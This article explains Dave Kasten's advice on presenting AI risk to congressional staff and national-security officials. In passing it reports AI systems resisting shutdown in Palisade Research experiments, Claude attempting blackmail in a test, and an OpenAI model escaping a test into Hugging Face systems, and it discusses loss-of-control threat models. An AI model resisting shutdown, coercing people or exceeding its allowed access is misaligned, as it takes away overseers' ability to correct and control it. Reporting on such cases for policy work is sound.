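# Dave Kasten's advice on communicating AI risk to Washington policymakers

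## Who Dave Kasten is and how Congress takes in a new issue

Dave Kasten is a policy advocate in Washington, DC, who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He is head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can hack and whether people can keep the most capable ones under control. He co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction. In forum posts, a newsletter and a podcast interview, Kasten explains how Washington works to people who worry about AI and have little experience of government. His practical advice covers what congressional aides and defense officials already believe and how an outsider can get them to listen.

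Kasten came to AI from consulting. His staff biography at Palisade Research lists work at McKinsey and at Booz Allen, a large federal contractor, for public agencies in defense, regulation and national security, and a period in corporate strategy at the video-game company Activision Blizzard. He then helped a British AI policy nonprofit develop its proposals. The biography doesn't name the nonprofit or give dates, but Kasten's posts suggest it was ControlAI, for which he advertised jobs in policy advocacy aimed at Congress and the British Parliament. He knows the security agencies as former clients, but the biography lists no job in a congressional office, and he seems to know Congress from visiting it as an advocate.

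His present employer, Palisade Research, does both technical and political work. It runs experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down, and its stated mission is to help people and institutions avoid permanent disempowerment by AI agents. Advocates usually call this danger "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Palisade's executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, helped build the information-security program at the AI company Anthropic and has helped advise the White House, the Defense Department and congressional offices.

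### What *A Narrow Path* asks for

The plan concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the earlier stage, when AI matches people across most mental work.) *A Narrow Path* assumes that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and asks governments to respond in three phases. In the first, Safety, countries would immediately create laws and institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they would add international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between states and secret projects by governments or private groups. In the third, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering powerful AI that stays under human control.

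In a newsletter essay, *Welcome to the Essay Meta*, Kasten counts *A Narrow Path* among his bigger achievements of 2024 and puts its length at about 80 pages. Readers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, were more divided. One objected to a rule in the first phase against AI systems improving other AI systems, saying it would add little safety and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimization, not code that people write by hand. Another reader then asked whether that definition covers nearly every useful AI system of today, including ChatGPT, because developers find the numerical weights of such systems by optimization. By the author's definition, it seems to. The rule would then spare most ordinary software but cover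 the AI industry's central product, which gives some idea of how big a step the plan would be for a legislature.

A reader also argued that governments cannot easily block progress in algorithms by watching large data centers, since better algorithms can come from elsewhere. Another worried that the company holding the plan's kill switch might hesitate to use it because doing so would cost the company a great deal of money.

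Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, defended the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode that also covers self-improving AI and the monitoring of training runs. ControlAI has since built a campaign on the plan, called the Direct Institutional Plan. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* presents the campaign as an application of the same principles and criticizes rival plans as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic. Under ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual countries adopt the measures at home before building pressure for a treaty, so national legislatures such as Congress are involved near the start. Any citizen can help by making the case to lawmakers, officials and the press.

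### Kasten's public record

Most of what Kasten has published about Washington is short. He posts on LessWrong as davekasten, often only a paragraph at a time, and he is careful to qualify his claims. He describes one hypothesis as very weakly held and based on anecdote, and elsewhere warns that he is reporting a common belief in Washington without endorsing it. He also notes when he is writing in a personal capacity about something related to his job. These qualifications matter because people repeating his remarks can easily present a guess as a rule.

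Kasten's longer material is scattered across a podcast, threads on X and a free Substack newsletter. He appeared on *The Bayesian Conspiracy* in an episode called "AI Policy in D.C.", about how people in the US government discuss AI, and the show's announcement described his account as hopeful. The newsletter covers much more than AI. Its entry in the directory Reletter, *So It Turns Out by Dave Kasten*, lists 69 issues over six years, and recent ones include a piece on the hacker conference DEF CON, a recommendation of a book on AI risk and a plea to write letters in February. *Welcome to the Essay Meta* is the issue closest to the subject of persuasion and is about why so many arguments about AI take the form of very long essays.

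All of this comes from one observer with good access, and Kasten offers no survey or count of meetings. Much of the advice makes sense only to a reader who knows how a congressional office works.

### Inside a congressional office

Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House of Representatives, and each of them votes on everything from crop insurance to satellites. No member can study all of it, so staffers, who work for a member or a committee, do most of the research. They also meet outside groups and advise on bills and votes. Someone who asks to meet a member will usually get a staffer, but the meeting is still worthwhile because members often act on their staffers' advice.

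A personal office works for one member. House rules allow a representative 18 permanent employees, but many of them, including some in offices back home, answer the phones, manage the schedule or help constituents deal with federal agencies. That leaves a handful of people to cover every subject Congress might legislate on. The person who handles technology may well handle health care and agriculture too.

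Orpheus, the forum name of an advocate then at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had some 50 to 70 meetings with such people in May and June 2023 and described them afterwards in a dialogue, Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus ranks the roles that matter for legislation from most to least influential:

- The chief of staff runs the office and weighs the politics of what the member does.
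- The legislative director oversees the member's work on bills and votes.
- Legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects.
- Legislative correspondents draft replies to constituents' mail, and often cover a few subjects of their own.
- Interns and fellows come for a limited time. Some fellows are scientists or engineers on a placement.

An issue usually enters this hierarchy near the middle and moves up. An assistant hears about it, decides that it deserves attention and writes a memo. The legislative director judges whether it fits what the member already cares about, and the chief of staff may ask whether it could hurt the member politically. The issue can stall at any of these steps even if nobody rejects the argument. The ranking is loose, though. Someone told Orpheus that every office is its own start-up, run however the member likes, and if a member trusts an intern as the expert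 on a subject, that intern can have real influence. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors.

### What one meeting can do

Attention is scarce in these offices. In Orpheus and hath's account, the typical staffer had something like 100 priorities and thought AI was important but had not found time to learn about it. Staffers often asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced systems.

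Orpheus typically wrote a short email, then met the staffer in the office or on Zoom. Such visits tend to last about half an hour. After a brief introduction, Orpheus spoke about global security risks from advanced AI, outlined a few ideas for regulation and paused for questions. Some staffers asked more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how the country could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, a short version of the idea written up like a bill.

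A half-hour meeting rarely leads to a bill. Orpheus estimated that most offices had neither the capacity nor the interest to lead on AI, and that in about 10% the member was keen enough to consider introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. In the other offices, a good meeting moved AI somewhat higher on the office's list of priorities, and a second contact could move it further. Staffers who were really interested followed up later by sending more questions, introducing a colleague or sharing a draft for comment. Orpheus credits this minority of cases with most of the trip's effect.

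Visitors should be wary of their own impressions, because staffers are supposed to be kind to people, as Orpheus points out, and will not tell a guest that the meeting wasted their time. The account also comes from a single advocate, when AI was new to Congress and unusually fashionable, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of how many offices are preparing AI bills today. The ranks and the shortage of time are less likely to have changed.

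### Committees and their chairs

The ranking above covers only personal offices, but much of the power over legislation lies with committees. Any member can introduce a bill, which the chamber then refers to a committee responsible for the subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills get neither and advance no further.

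Committee staff work for the committee that drafts and advances bills on a subject. They cover far fewer subjects than an assistant in a personal office, and often work on the same ones for years. They write bill text, negotiate changes and help choose hearing witnesses. The majority and minority parties have separate teams. The main committees for AI include the Senate's Commerce Committee and the House's Energy and Commerce Committee. The armed services committees handle military uses and write the defense authorization act. Congress passes one nearly every year, so members often try to attach stalled proposals to it.

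A bill that leaves committee still needs floor time, which party leaders largely control. It then needs the other chamber's agreement and the president's signature. Orpheus left Washington struck by how many of these steps a bill can fail at for boring reasons. In 2023 Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, so a bill needed support from both parties to pass.

A personal office is still worth visiting. If its member sits on the right committee, they can put a question to a witness or offer an amendment at markup, and a staffer in the personal office will usually prepare it. Any member can co-sponsor a bill, sign a letter to an agency or press the chair for a hearing. A staffer can agree to these small requests far sooner than to a 20-year prohibition.

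### National-security officials

Kasten's other audience, national-security officials, works mostly outside Congress. Here the term covers people working in defense, intelligence, diplomacy and homeland security, along with the think tanks and former officials around them. This wider group is included because people move between it and the government. An official who leaves when the White House changes party may spend four years at a think tank and then return in a more senior job, with whatever views about AI they picked up in between.

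National security officials work differently from congressional staffers, and this affects how they respond to a warning about AI. A legislative assistant covers many subjects for one politician who must win the next election, while an intelligence analyst may spend years on a single country's missile program, using classified material that a visiting advocate will never see. Officials are also used to thinking about enemies, mass death and events that have never happened, because planning for them is part of the job. They can often act without a new law. Under powers Congress has already granted, the executive branch can restrict exports, impose sanctions or start an intelligence operation. The most extreme option is a kinetic response, which means using physical military force, for example in answer to a cyberattack. Congress funds and oversees this work, largely through the armed services,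 intelligence and appropriations committees.

These officials also have a standard playbook for dangerous new technologies, as Orpheus understood it in a later review of the 2023 dialogue. Under this playbook, the United States must lead in developing the technology, because the main threat is that an adversary gets it first and takes the country by surprise. Orpheus thinks the playbook fails for AI mainly because of misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Building a system first gives little protection if its builders cannot control it. An advocate making this point has to choose whether to frame the risk as extinction, a foreign threat, mass casualties or lost jobs.

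The same review warns that American officials will judge any international agreement mainly by what it does for American interests, and that appeals on behalf of humanity tend to overlook this. This is awkward for *A Narrow Path*, which bases its case on human survival and, from its second phase onward, depends on institutions that rival powers would have to share.

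## Kasten's advice on getting a hearing and being believed

Kasten's simplest advice is that "you can just email a Congressional office and get a meeting". He doesn't say how often this works or provide a sample email. He seems to be writing for people who have never asked for a meeting because they assume Congress only meets with lobbyists and donors.

One LessWrong reader asked, only partly joking, whether this meant going to Washington, which the reader hated doing. Kasten replied that members of Congress also have local offices where constituents can meet staff. Someone in Berkeley could see Representative Simon's staff in Oakland or Senator Padilla's in San Francisco. Most offices will also meet by Zoom or phone, though some strongly prefer to meet in person.

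Other guides broadly agree, with some qualifications. PauseAI's *US lobby guide*, from a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI, says every citizen has three offices to approach, one representative's and two senators'. It suggests finding a meeting-request form on the member's website, then emailing or phoning, and warns that larger offices may take some persistence. The American Institute of Physics, or AIP, told scientists in 1995 that their own members would be much easier to see than anyone else's, and representatives easier than senators. So Kasten's advice about "a Congressional office" probably works best with the office of one of your own members. A committee chair from another state may matter more to an AI bill, but has less reason to reply to you.

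Where the email goes also matters. In IVN's *An Insider's Guide to Contacting Your Elected Representatives*, a former congressional staffer ranks the ways to make contact and puts the general email form on the member's website last. Phone calls to the district office and the main Washington line rank higher, even though interns often answer them, and a warm introduction always beats a cold call. The office sorts messages from the web form in a batch once a day, so someone following Kasten's advice would probably do better to send a short email to the staffer who covers technology.

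Members of Congress rarely attend meetings with outside groups themselves because they can't spare 30 to 60 minutes for each group that asks, according to TechCongress' *Mastering the Congressional Meeting* (2018), a guide from a program that places technologists in Congress. KCUR (2014) reported on an experiment that tested whether donors get better access. The political scientist David Broockman and a colleague emailed 191 members to request a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The emails were identical except that some described the visitors as "local campaign donors" and others as "local constituents". The constituents almost never got to meet the member, the chief of staff or the legislative director, while the donors were more than three times as likely to. Offices may have assumed that donors were more engaged and better informed, so money isn't the only possible explanation.

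None of this contradicts Kasten, since he promised a meeting without saying with whom. But it suggests that an ordinary email usually leads to a meeting with someone junior, which is still a reasonable place to start with a new subject.

### Answering a request for comments

In early 2025, Kasten told LessWrong readers that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was accepting public comments by email on what its AI Action Plan should include. He said that officials would actually read the comments, and that a large number of comments on an issue usually influences any White House's policy. He was also working on a submission for his employer.

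The first claim is easy to believe, since someone had to draft the plan and had asked for material. The second is harder to judge, and Kasten gave no example of comments changing a policy. When an agency proposes a regulation, it generally has a legal duty to answer significant comments, and a court can throw the rule out if it doesn't. It has no such duty when it only requests ideas. Officials who receive a thousand letters about extinction might be persuaded that voters care, or they might read the letters and still write the plan they already had in mind. But a comment takes an evening at most to write, so it can be worth writing even if the chance of success is low.

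Readers were less sure what to say. One planned to propose a committee that would study the opportunities and risks in private, as Roosevelt had done after Einstein's letter about nuclear weapons. They thought it useless to ask for a slowdown, because the White House talked about reducing regulatory barriers in its request. They planned to stress rapid job losses and adversaries stealing American AI instead, and might leave out extinction. They also worried that a government that grasped the power of AGI might decide to build it first, or use it to entrench its own rule. Someone replied that governments were already doing most of what a person who wanted to speed up AGI would ask for, so making them more aware of it added relatively little risk. Another reader wanted a group to watch for requests like the White House's and help knowledgeable people respond, which would be useful if the number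 of responses matters as much as Kasten thinks.

### Why Washington listens to people who resign

A speaker who gets a hearing won't necessarily be believed. At LessOnline, a gathering for readers and writers of LessWrong and similar blogs, a group that included employees of leading AI companies discussed whether Washington listens to whistleblowers. Kasten said Washington has a script for them, and that resigning in protest has been a key part of it, especially since the Nixon years. He didn't give an example, but the most famous is from October 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

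Kasten's evidence comes from a 2024 New Yorker article by David Kirkpatrick about the intelligence officials who warn of foreign interference in elections. A group of career experts recommends what to disclose, and a group of leaders can overrule them. The chair of the experts told Kirkpatrick that the leaders had never done so, but that if they did, the chair would have to speak out, and "that is why we pick a career civil servant who is retirement-eligible." Kirkpatrick explains that such a chair can resign in protest.

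It's a good example because the officials planned for the resignation in advance and chose someone who could afford to leave, which makes the threat believable to the leaders. But the chair said nobody had needed to carry it out, so the story shows that officials take the norm seriously without showing what happens after someone quits. A commenter added that journalists had just resigned from *The Washington Post* over its owner Jeff Bezos's intervention in the paper. Someone, apparently Kasten, replied that this "really reveals something" about journalism as a profession. Reporters who would resign over a principle themselves are presumably quicker to take an AI researcher's resignation seriously.

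Kasten doesn't explain why the signal works. It probably works because someone who resigns, unlike an outside advocate, has seen the organization from the inside and has given something up to talk about it.

Many former employees have signed nondisclosure agreements, which limit what they can reveal. Kasten suggested that someone encourage law enforcement or Congress to subpoena the people who had resigned from OpenAI. He believed that such an agreement can't be enforced against a subpoena, although the former employer can ask for a protective order covering the testimony. He added that he isn't a lawyer but has worked with many. One reader asked, "A subpoena for what?" A congressional committee needs a subject it is entitled to investigate, and usually a chair who wants to investigate it, so the suggestion depends on somebody in Congress already being interested.

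Kasten's claim about resignations got a much harder test in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what he considered irresponsible development of AI (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Within two days, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported alarm on Capitol Hill and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The senators were Amy Klobuchar, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune, so two of the people best placed to move such a bill were involved. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms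 and beyond*, people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive.

The momentum didn't last. A day after the first report, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs.

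This fits Kasten's claim that Washington listens, since he didn't say that it legislates. The resignation also wasn't the only reason lawmakers listened. LaCasse describes their growing worry, after several high-profile cyber incidents, about developers losing control of their models, so a resignation in a quieter month might have got much less attention.

### The senior people at a think-tank event

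An advocate who gets a hearing has to guess what the listeners already believe. The morning after a think-tank event in Washington, Kasten reported that the average guest was convinced AI was a problem but was thinking of near-term harms and AI ethics. The guests with the highest rank and status seemed much more concerned about catastrophe. He called this a very weird set of selection effects and said he wasn't sure what to make of it.

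Readers supplied several explanations:

- It takes status to raise a big problem. Junior people may complain about minor issues, but others slap them down if they question a whole industry.
- Senior people may have risen because they are better at abstract, long-term thinking, or may simply have the job of preventing disasters while others handle the rest.
- Rich and powerful people have some protection from everyday harms such as losing a job. The average guest doesn't, so each group worries about what could actually hurt it.

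The reader who proposed the last two added that neither implies the senior people are right. Another commenter made a similar point about experience and asked whether by status Kasten meant expertise, education, prestigious schools or a richer country. Kasten answered that he meant more or less all of them, except that everyone he had talked to was American, British or Canadian.

Kasten found the first explanation plausible for some people but thought something else was going on too. Some guests seemed to align themselves with near-term harms because they thought that position was higher status, even though the highest-status people in the room plainly disagreed. The other explanations resembled ones he had already considered. He said he didn't have nearly enough evidence to choose among them.

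That was the right call. One evening is enough to establish that some senior people in Washington take catastrophic risk seriously, but not how many do or whether their views are related to rank. Senior people who think AI is a minor issue may not go to AI events at all, while their junior colleagues go because it's their job. Guests may also shade their views when talking to someone who works on extinction risk. To separate these possibilities, somebody would have to ask the same questions of people at every rank, including those who didn't attend.

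The same limit applies to the tip about email. One person getting a meeting shows that it is possible, but finding out how often it happens would require counting all the requests, including the ignored ones. The think-tank story is still modestly useful to advocates as a reminder that the most senior person present may not need the mildest version of the argument.

### Long essays, short memos and a spreadsheet

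Kasten also wondered on LessWrong why people keep making the case about AI in very long essays, including *A Narrow Path*, and offered three guesses. It may be a historical accident, with others copying one essay that did well. Essays may be seen as serious, high-status writing, and people want that status for their ideas. Or the form may suit the subject, because Montaigne, who invented the essay, used it to work out half-formed thoughts, and nobody is certain about AGI.

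One reader asked what would work better. A paper in *Nature* might appear two years later behind a paywall, and a book might take three years. A newspaper op-ed allows 750 words, and CNN would cut an interview down to five minutes. The reader's last option was interpretive dance in front of the Lincoln Memorial. Another reader thought the length was useful because it leaves room for the writer to give reasons as well as opinions and to show knowledge of the subject. By this account, *A Narrow Path* shows that its authors have thought hard, whereas readers of a shorter piece have to guess whether its authors have. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have less need to show this because readers already know who they are.

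In *Welcome to the Essay Meta*, Kasten uses a video game term for the set of strategies that works best under current conditions. He thinks conditions now favor essays because people have stopped trusting institutions. Readers who doubt official experts may still trust an individual who knows the subject and admits to being biased. Kasten's main example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts an arms race to build superintelligence. Ivanka Trump cited it, and Kasten sees its influence in statements by Donald Trump and the incoming administration. He also repeats a report, which he believes, that a 25,000-word essay by Patrick McKenzie on cryptocurrency and bank accounts was circulating among very senior people in Washington.

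The traditional Washington skill is writing one- or two-page memos. Kasten thinks these are still useful for some audiences but much less effective than they were, because they are "too short to be truly compelling or opinionated, too long to be tweeted out." He argues that policymakers have the same phones as everyone else and would rather read something with flair than a bureaucratic memo. Ambitious young policy staff already read long newsletters and listen to podcasts for hours.

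Kasten draws his examples from long essays that succeeded, though, and few people remember the ones that failed. An 80-page plan is a lot for a busy congressional staffer to read, and the staffer will probably still have to condense it into a memo for the boss. An essay may be more useful for interesting people before a meeting, or for giving people who are already interested something to share. It also won't necessarily spread the conclusion an advocate wants. Kasten considers Aschenbrenner's essay plausibly the most influential of 2024, and he agrees with it about the problem but rejects many of its solutions.

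On another occasion, Kasten asked for an up-to-date collection of every existing AI safety policy proposal. He expected each reader to reply that their own proposal was already great and the government should just adopt it. He explained that the collection was meant to convince someone who needs to see a spreadsheet of all the ideas and the reason number three is the best. An official who has to defend a choice to a boss will be asked what else they considered, and a single essay, however good, usually won't give them an answer.

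## Presenting AI risk as a national-security problem

Advocates also have to decide how to describe the danger. Defense and intelligence officials already plan for mass death, hostile states, spies and secrets. A warning about AI in those terms should need less explaining than one about the goals of machines, and it should reach people who have the power to act. Kasten never sets this argument out in one place. Readers have to piece it together from short posts and replies, and some of the steps are inference:

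1. People in national security came to terms with the possibility that everyone might die longer ago than people in AI safety did. (Kasten offers this as a guess.)
2. They assume that China is hostile and negotiates in bad faith. (Kasten reports this without endorsing it.)
3. They accept military force as an answer to some cyberattacks, and would find it strange to rule force out against a major threat. (Kasten states this.)
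4. They have methods for handling dangerous information and limiting the damage spies can do. (Kasten states most of this.)
5. A risk described in these terms fits habits, offices and legal powers that already exist. (Inference.)
6. Advocates should therefore describe AI risk this way. (Mostly inference, though Kasten does recommend particular changes of wording.)

Kasten comes close to the fifth step when he lists what governments do especially well in testing AI models. Governments are independent of the developers and can spot patterns across several companies' work. They can also draw on classified intelligence about who is misusing which model, or check whether a model can design parts of a nuclear weapon. Security agencies are therefore unusually well placed to do the testing that an advocate would ask for.

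The first step is the weakest. Kasten calls it "super weakly held and based on anecdote". He is even less sure of his explanation, which is that the field is older and many of its members first thought seriously about a Russian nuclear attack in the 1980s. Those people are now near retirement, so the difference may be shrinking. Their experience could also work against an advocate, because someone who has lived with the threat of nuclear war for 40 years may conclude that the country can live with AI risk too.

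### Force and the fear of gaffes

Kasten's remarks about force come from a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarizes the paper as arguing that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. Kasten liked that the paper openly included missile strikes on data centers. He was confused that AI policy writers seemed to rule out kinetic responses without noticing, when security policymakers had already accepted them for some cyberattacks. He added that any day American troops go into combat is a bad day, and that nobody should choose such measures lightly.

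A reader replied that many people in AI policy would accept the use of force in some AI scenarios if pressed, but consider it a gaffe to say so. Kasten wrote that he was probably too much of a Washington insider to see why. In Washington, he said, the gaffe would be calling something a major national-security threat and then ruling out ever using the military against it. The reader cited a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Opponents mocked Yudkowsky for the proposal, and people had since told the reader that making it was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy.

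Another reader challenged Kasten's comparison because Yudkowsky wanted to strike data centers that broke an international agreement, before they had harmed anyone, whereas the cyber policy is about retaliation. The difference is serious because a president who bombs a data center to prevent a disaster can justify it only with a forecast, rather than with visible damage like that from an attack on the power grid. The same reader thought Yudkowsky could have reached security readers better by explaining how countries would agree on a ban, track the chips and escalate in stages. The reader said most officials lack the time or inclination to assess an argument from first principles and need concrete evidence or expert opinion.

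Kasten is right about the official position on cyberattacks. According to *Virtual Aggression, Real World Response*, an article in the Air Force's Airman Magazine, the Defense Department made clear in 2015 that it could answer one with a kinetic response. The article gives the example of an air strike after an attack on the power grid, and describes the drone strike that killed Junaid Hussain, the leader of ISIS's hacking group, in August 2015. But the United States was already at war with ISIS, so the drone strike is weak evidence of how it would respond to a cyberattack by a state.

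The policy is also vague. The Federation of American Scientists' *Are offensive cyber operations an act of war?* quotes Thomas Atkin, a Defense Department official, who told Congress that the government had not defined an act of war in cyberspace. Atkin said officials consider deaths, injuries and property damage, along with the context and who was responsible.

In practice the government has been restrained, treating most cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes, according to Harding (2025). *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding's paper, describes three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that tested whether deaths would push policymakers toward stronger responses, even kinetic ones. The games revealed dangerous confusion about what to do. The present White House talks more aggressively. Defense One (2025) quoted Alexei Bulazel, a White House security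 official, as saying that "not responding is escalatory in its own right". Kasten's point holds regardless of how the government responds to cyberattacks, because it concerns what a Washington official can say without embarrassment.

His complaint about AI policy writers holds up less well today, because an advocate who brings up force can now cite published work on the subject. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage against its critics, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for it into separate claims and examines them.

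### "Warning shots" and "infohazards"

People who worry about AI often use "warning shot" for an early accident that might alarm the public in time to prevent a worse one. Kasten really dislikes the term and suggests "mass casualty event" instead if the event could kill many people.

Kasten has a point about how people use the term "warning shot". An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, once loosely defined a warning shot as something at least a tenth as deadly as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Calling such an event a warning would sound callous to an official whose job is to prevent attacks like these.

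But "warning shot" and "mass casualty event" don't cover the same events. A reader told Kasten that an AI system that nearly escapes its developer's control, or commits a major fraud, could be a warning shot without killing anyone, and Kasten agreed. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in a comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that by definition nothing bad happens in a warning shot, and that if something does, the right word is "disaster". It seems sensible to use "mass casualty event" when people die and a plain term such as "containment failure" when nobody does. The post itself argues against hoping that a disaster would persuade anyone, since the AI industry might suppress the true cause or the public might not believe it.

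Kasten also objects to the term "infohazard", which means information that could do harm if it spread. He calls it a conceptual dead end because somebody has to handle the information to reduce the risk. For most such hazards, he says, the right approach is to set up a team, often in government, and accept that its members will be exposed. For example, analysts who try to stop ISIS have to watch its beheading videos, and some of them are harmed by it.

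One reader thought only a very short list of responsible people should be told. Kasten replied that a secret needs other protections as well, because he couldn't be sure of spotting a foreign spy among his own friends when even the US intelligence community can't do that. Other readers defended the word, arguing that information is usually good to have, so a name for the exceptions is useful. Kasten accepted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more detailed classification was useful. He thought that one of its categories, the "development hazard" (knowledge that helps people build something harmful), drives most thinking about AI. But he doubted that anyone could write good rules for dangerous information, even about AI, by thinking mainly about that category.

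The exchange suggests that when advocates tell an official that an AI finding is too dangerous to discuss, the official will probably ask who may see it, where it is stored and what happens if it leaks. Kasten read Anthropic's safety policy with similar security concerns. He praised a revision for being more "professionally paranoid", but wanted more in it about stopping human spies. He recommends Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* to anyone who wants to understand how security people think.

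### What Washington assumes about China

Kasten writes that officials in Washington assume by default that China is a faithless negotiating partner that will want to pick a war with America in 2027 or later. Many people outside Washington, he says, don't realize how basic this assumption is. He says he is "reporting, not endorsing" it, and that it is deeply unclear to him why anyone should take another country's statements about the year of a war at face value.

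A reader found Kasten's wording strange, arguing that China wants to control the territory it claims, including Taiwan, without American interference, and doesn't want a war with a nuclear power for its own sake. Kasten understood the objection but stood by his phrase, which he thought captured something true about how people in Washington see the issue.

Another reader asked who held this belief, and whether China had ever announced such a war. The first source offered was weak evidence because it mentioned war only in a quotation from a 2006 Chinese white paper, which set a goal of being able to win high-technology wars by mid-century. Somebody, apparently Kasten, then cited a January 2024 Reuters report and said that Washington generally believes Xi Jinping has ordered his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Other readers explained that 2027 is China's target for modernizing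 its forces, so the belief is that China won't start a war before then. But Xi could order his military to be ready without having decided to invade, and an invasion of Taiwan would become a war with America only if America joined it. With 2027 weeks away, an advocate should avoid repeating the date as a prediction.

The assumption about bad faith matters more for AI policy. *A Narrow Path* eventually requires international institutions, and an official who expects China to cheat will ask how anyone would detect it. Advocates can answer if their proposal includes inspections or chip tracking, but not if it relies on shared human interests. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kasten also told a writer to study how each government sees the other, and why.

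Some people reject this framing altogether. *China Derangement Syndrome* challenges the claim that China is an aggressor, which investors and AI executives use to justify trying to win a race. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* complains that the Center for AI Safety's newsletter hid some truths and emphasized others, encouraging people to think in terms of conflict. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* suspects that "China" serves mainly as a simple story to get agencies and companies to act, and compares it to the fear of communism that left thousands of nuclear warheads pointed at cities. These writers object to the assumption's effects, which is compatible with Kasten's claim that the assumption is widespread.

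### What security professionals told a survey

A 2026 survey is a better test of Kasten's picture than his anecdotes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 111 practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Among respondents who gave both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

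These people don't seem to need the warning disguised, but they see AI mainly as something an enemy might use. Asked for the top threats, 72% named misuse by adversaries, while 39% named people gradually handing over control to AI systems. Talking about security in general will probably start a conversation about misuse, so an advocate has to bring up loss of control deliberately.

Security officials' readiness to believe in a threat also doesn't prove that the threat is real. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a summary of the launch event, reports that the biosecurity adviser Melissa Hopkins was surprised that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. She had found less agreement among people who build AI models for biology or have laboratory experience.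 Security officials may understand attackers better than biologists do, or they may just be used to expecting attacks.

The sample isn't typical of the agencies either. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. The middle half of answers about control also ranged from 15% to 75%.

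The survey casts some doubt on the step about existing powers, because respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that AI was escaping control. Officials could still demand information after an incident, even though nobody had clear responsibility for stopping the next model that escaped. In July 2026, shortly after the survey closed, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

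### A faster race and fewer people in charge

Describing AI risk in security terms can draw attention to the wrong policy. At a congressional roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress ignored key security concerns. A listener could easily take this as a reason to build AI faster, which would make losing control of it more likely.

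Lawmakers can also raise the risk of losing control of AI at a hearing about competition. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes an account of a House hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the account, it was supposed to be a routine session about competition with China, but members took up the possibility of a machine uprising. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. A witness from the company tried to reassure Dunn, who said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

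Kasten appears to have written a LessWrong reply to the worry about a race, arguing that governments were already speeding up AGI, so warning them added little risk. The argument has some merit, but governments could speed up AGI more than they do now. A government that pays for a crash program and removes safety rules could still shorten the time available for research on control.

Kasten also notes that a crash program might slow AI development at first. Turning private AI development into one national effort, like the Manhattan Project, would mean reorganizing companies and staff, which he thinks could delay work by six months to a year. In a close race, the government might refuse to accept that delay. Even if it did accept it, Kasten says the delay is no reason to want a crash program, because the program could speed up development in the long run.

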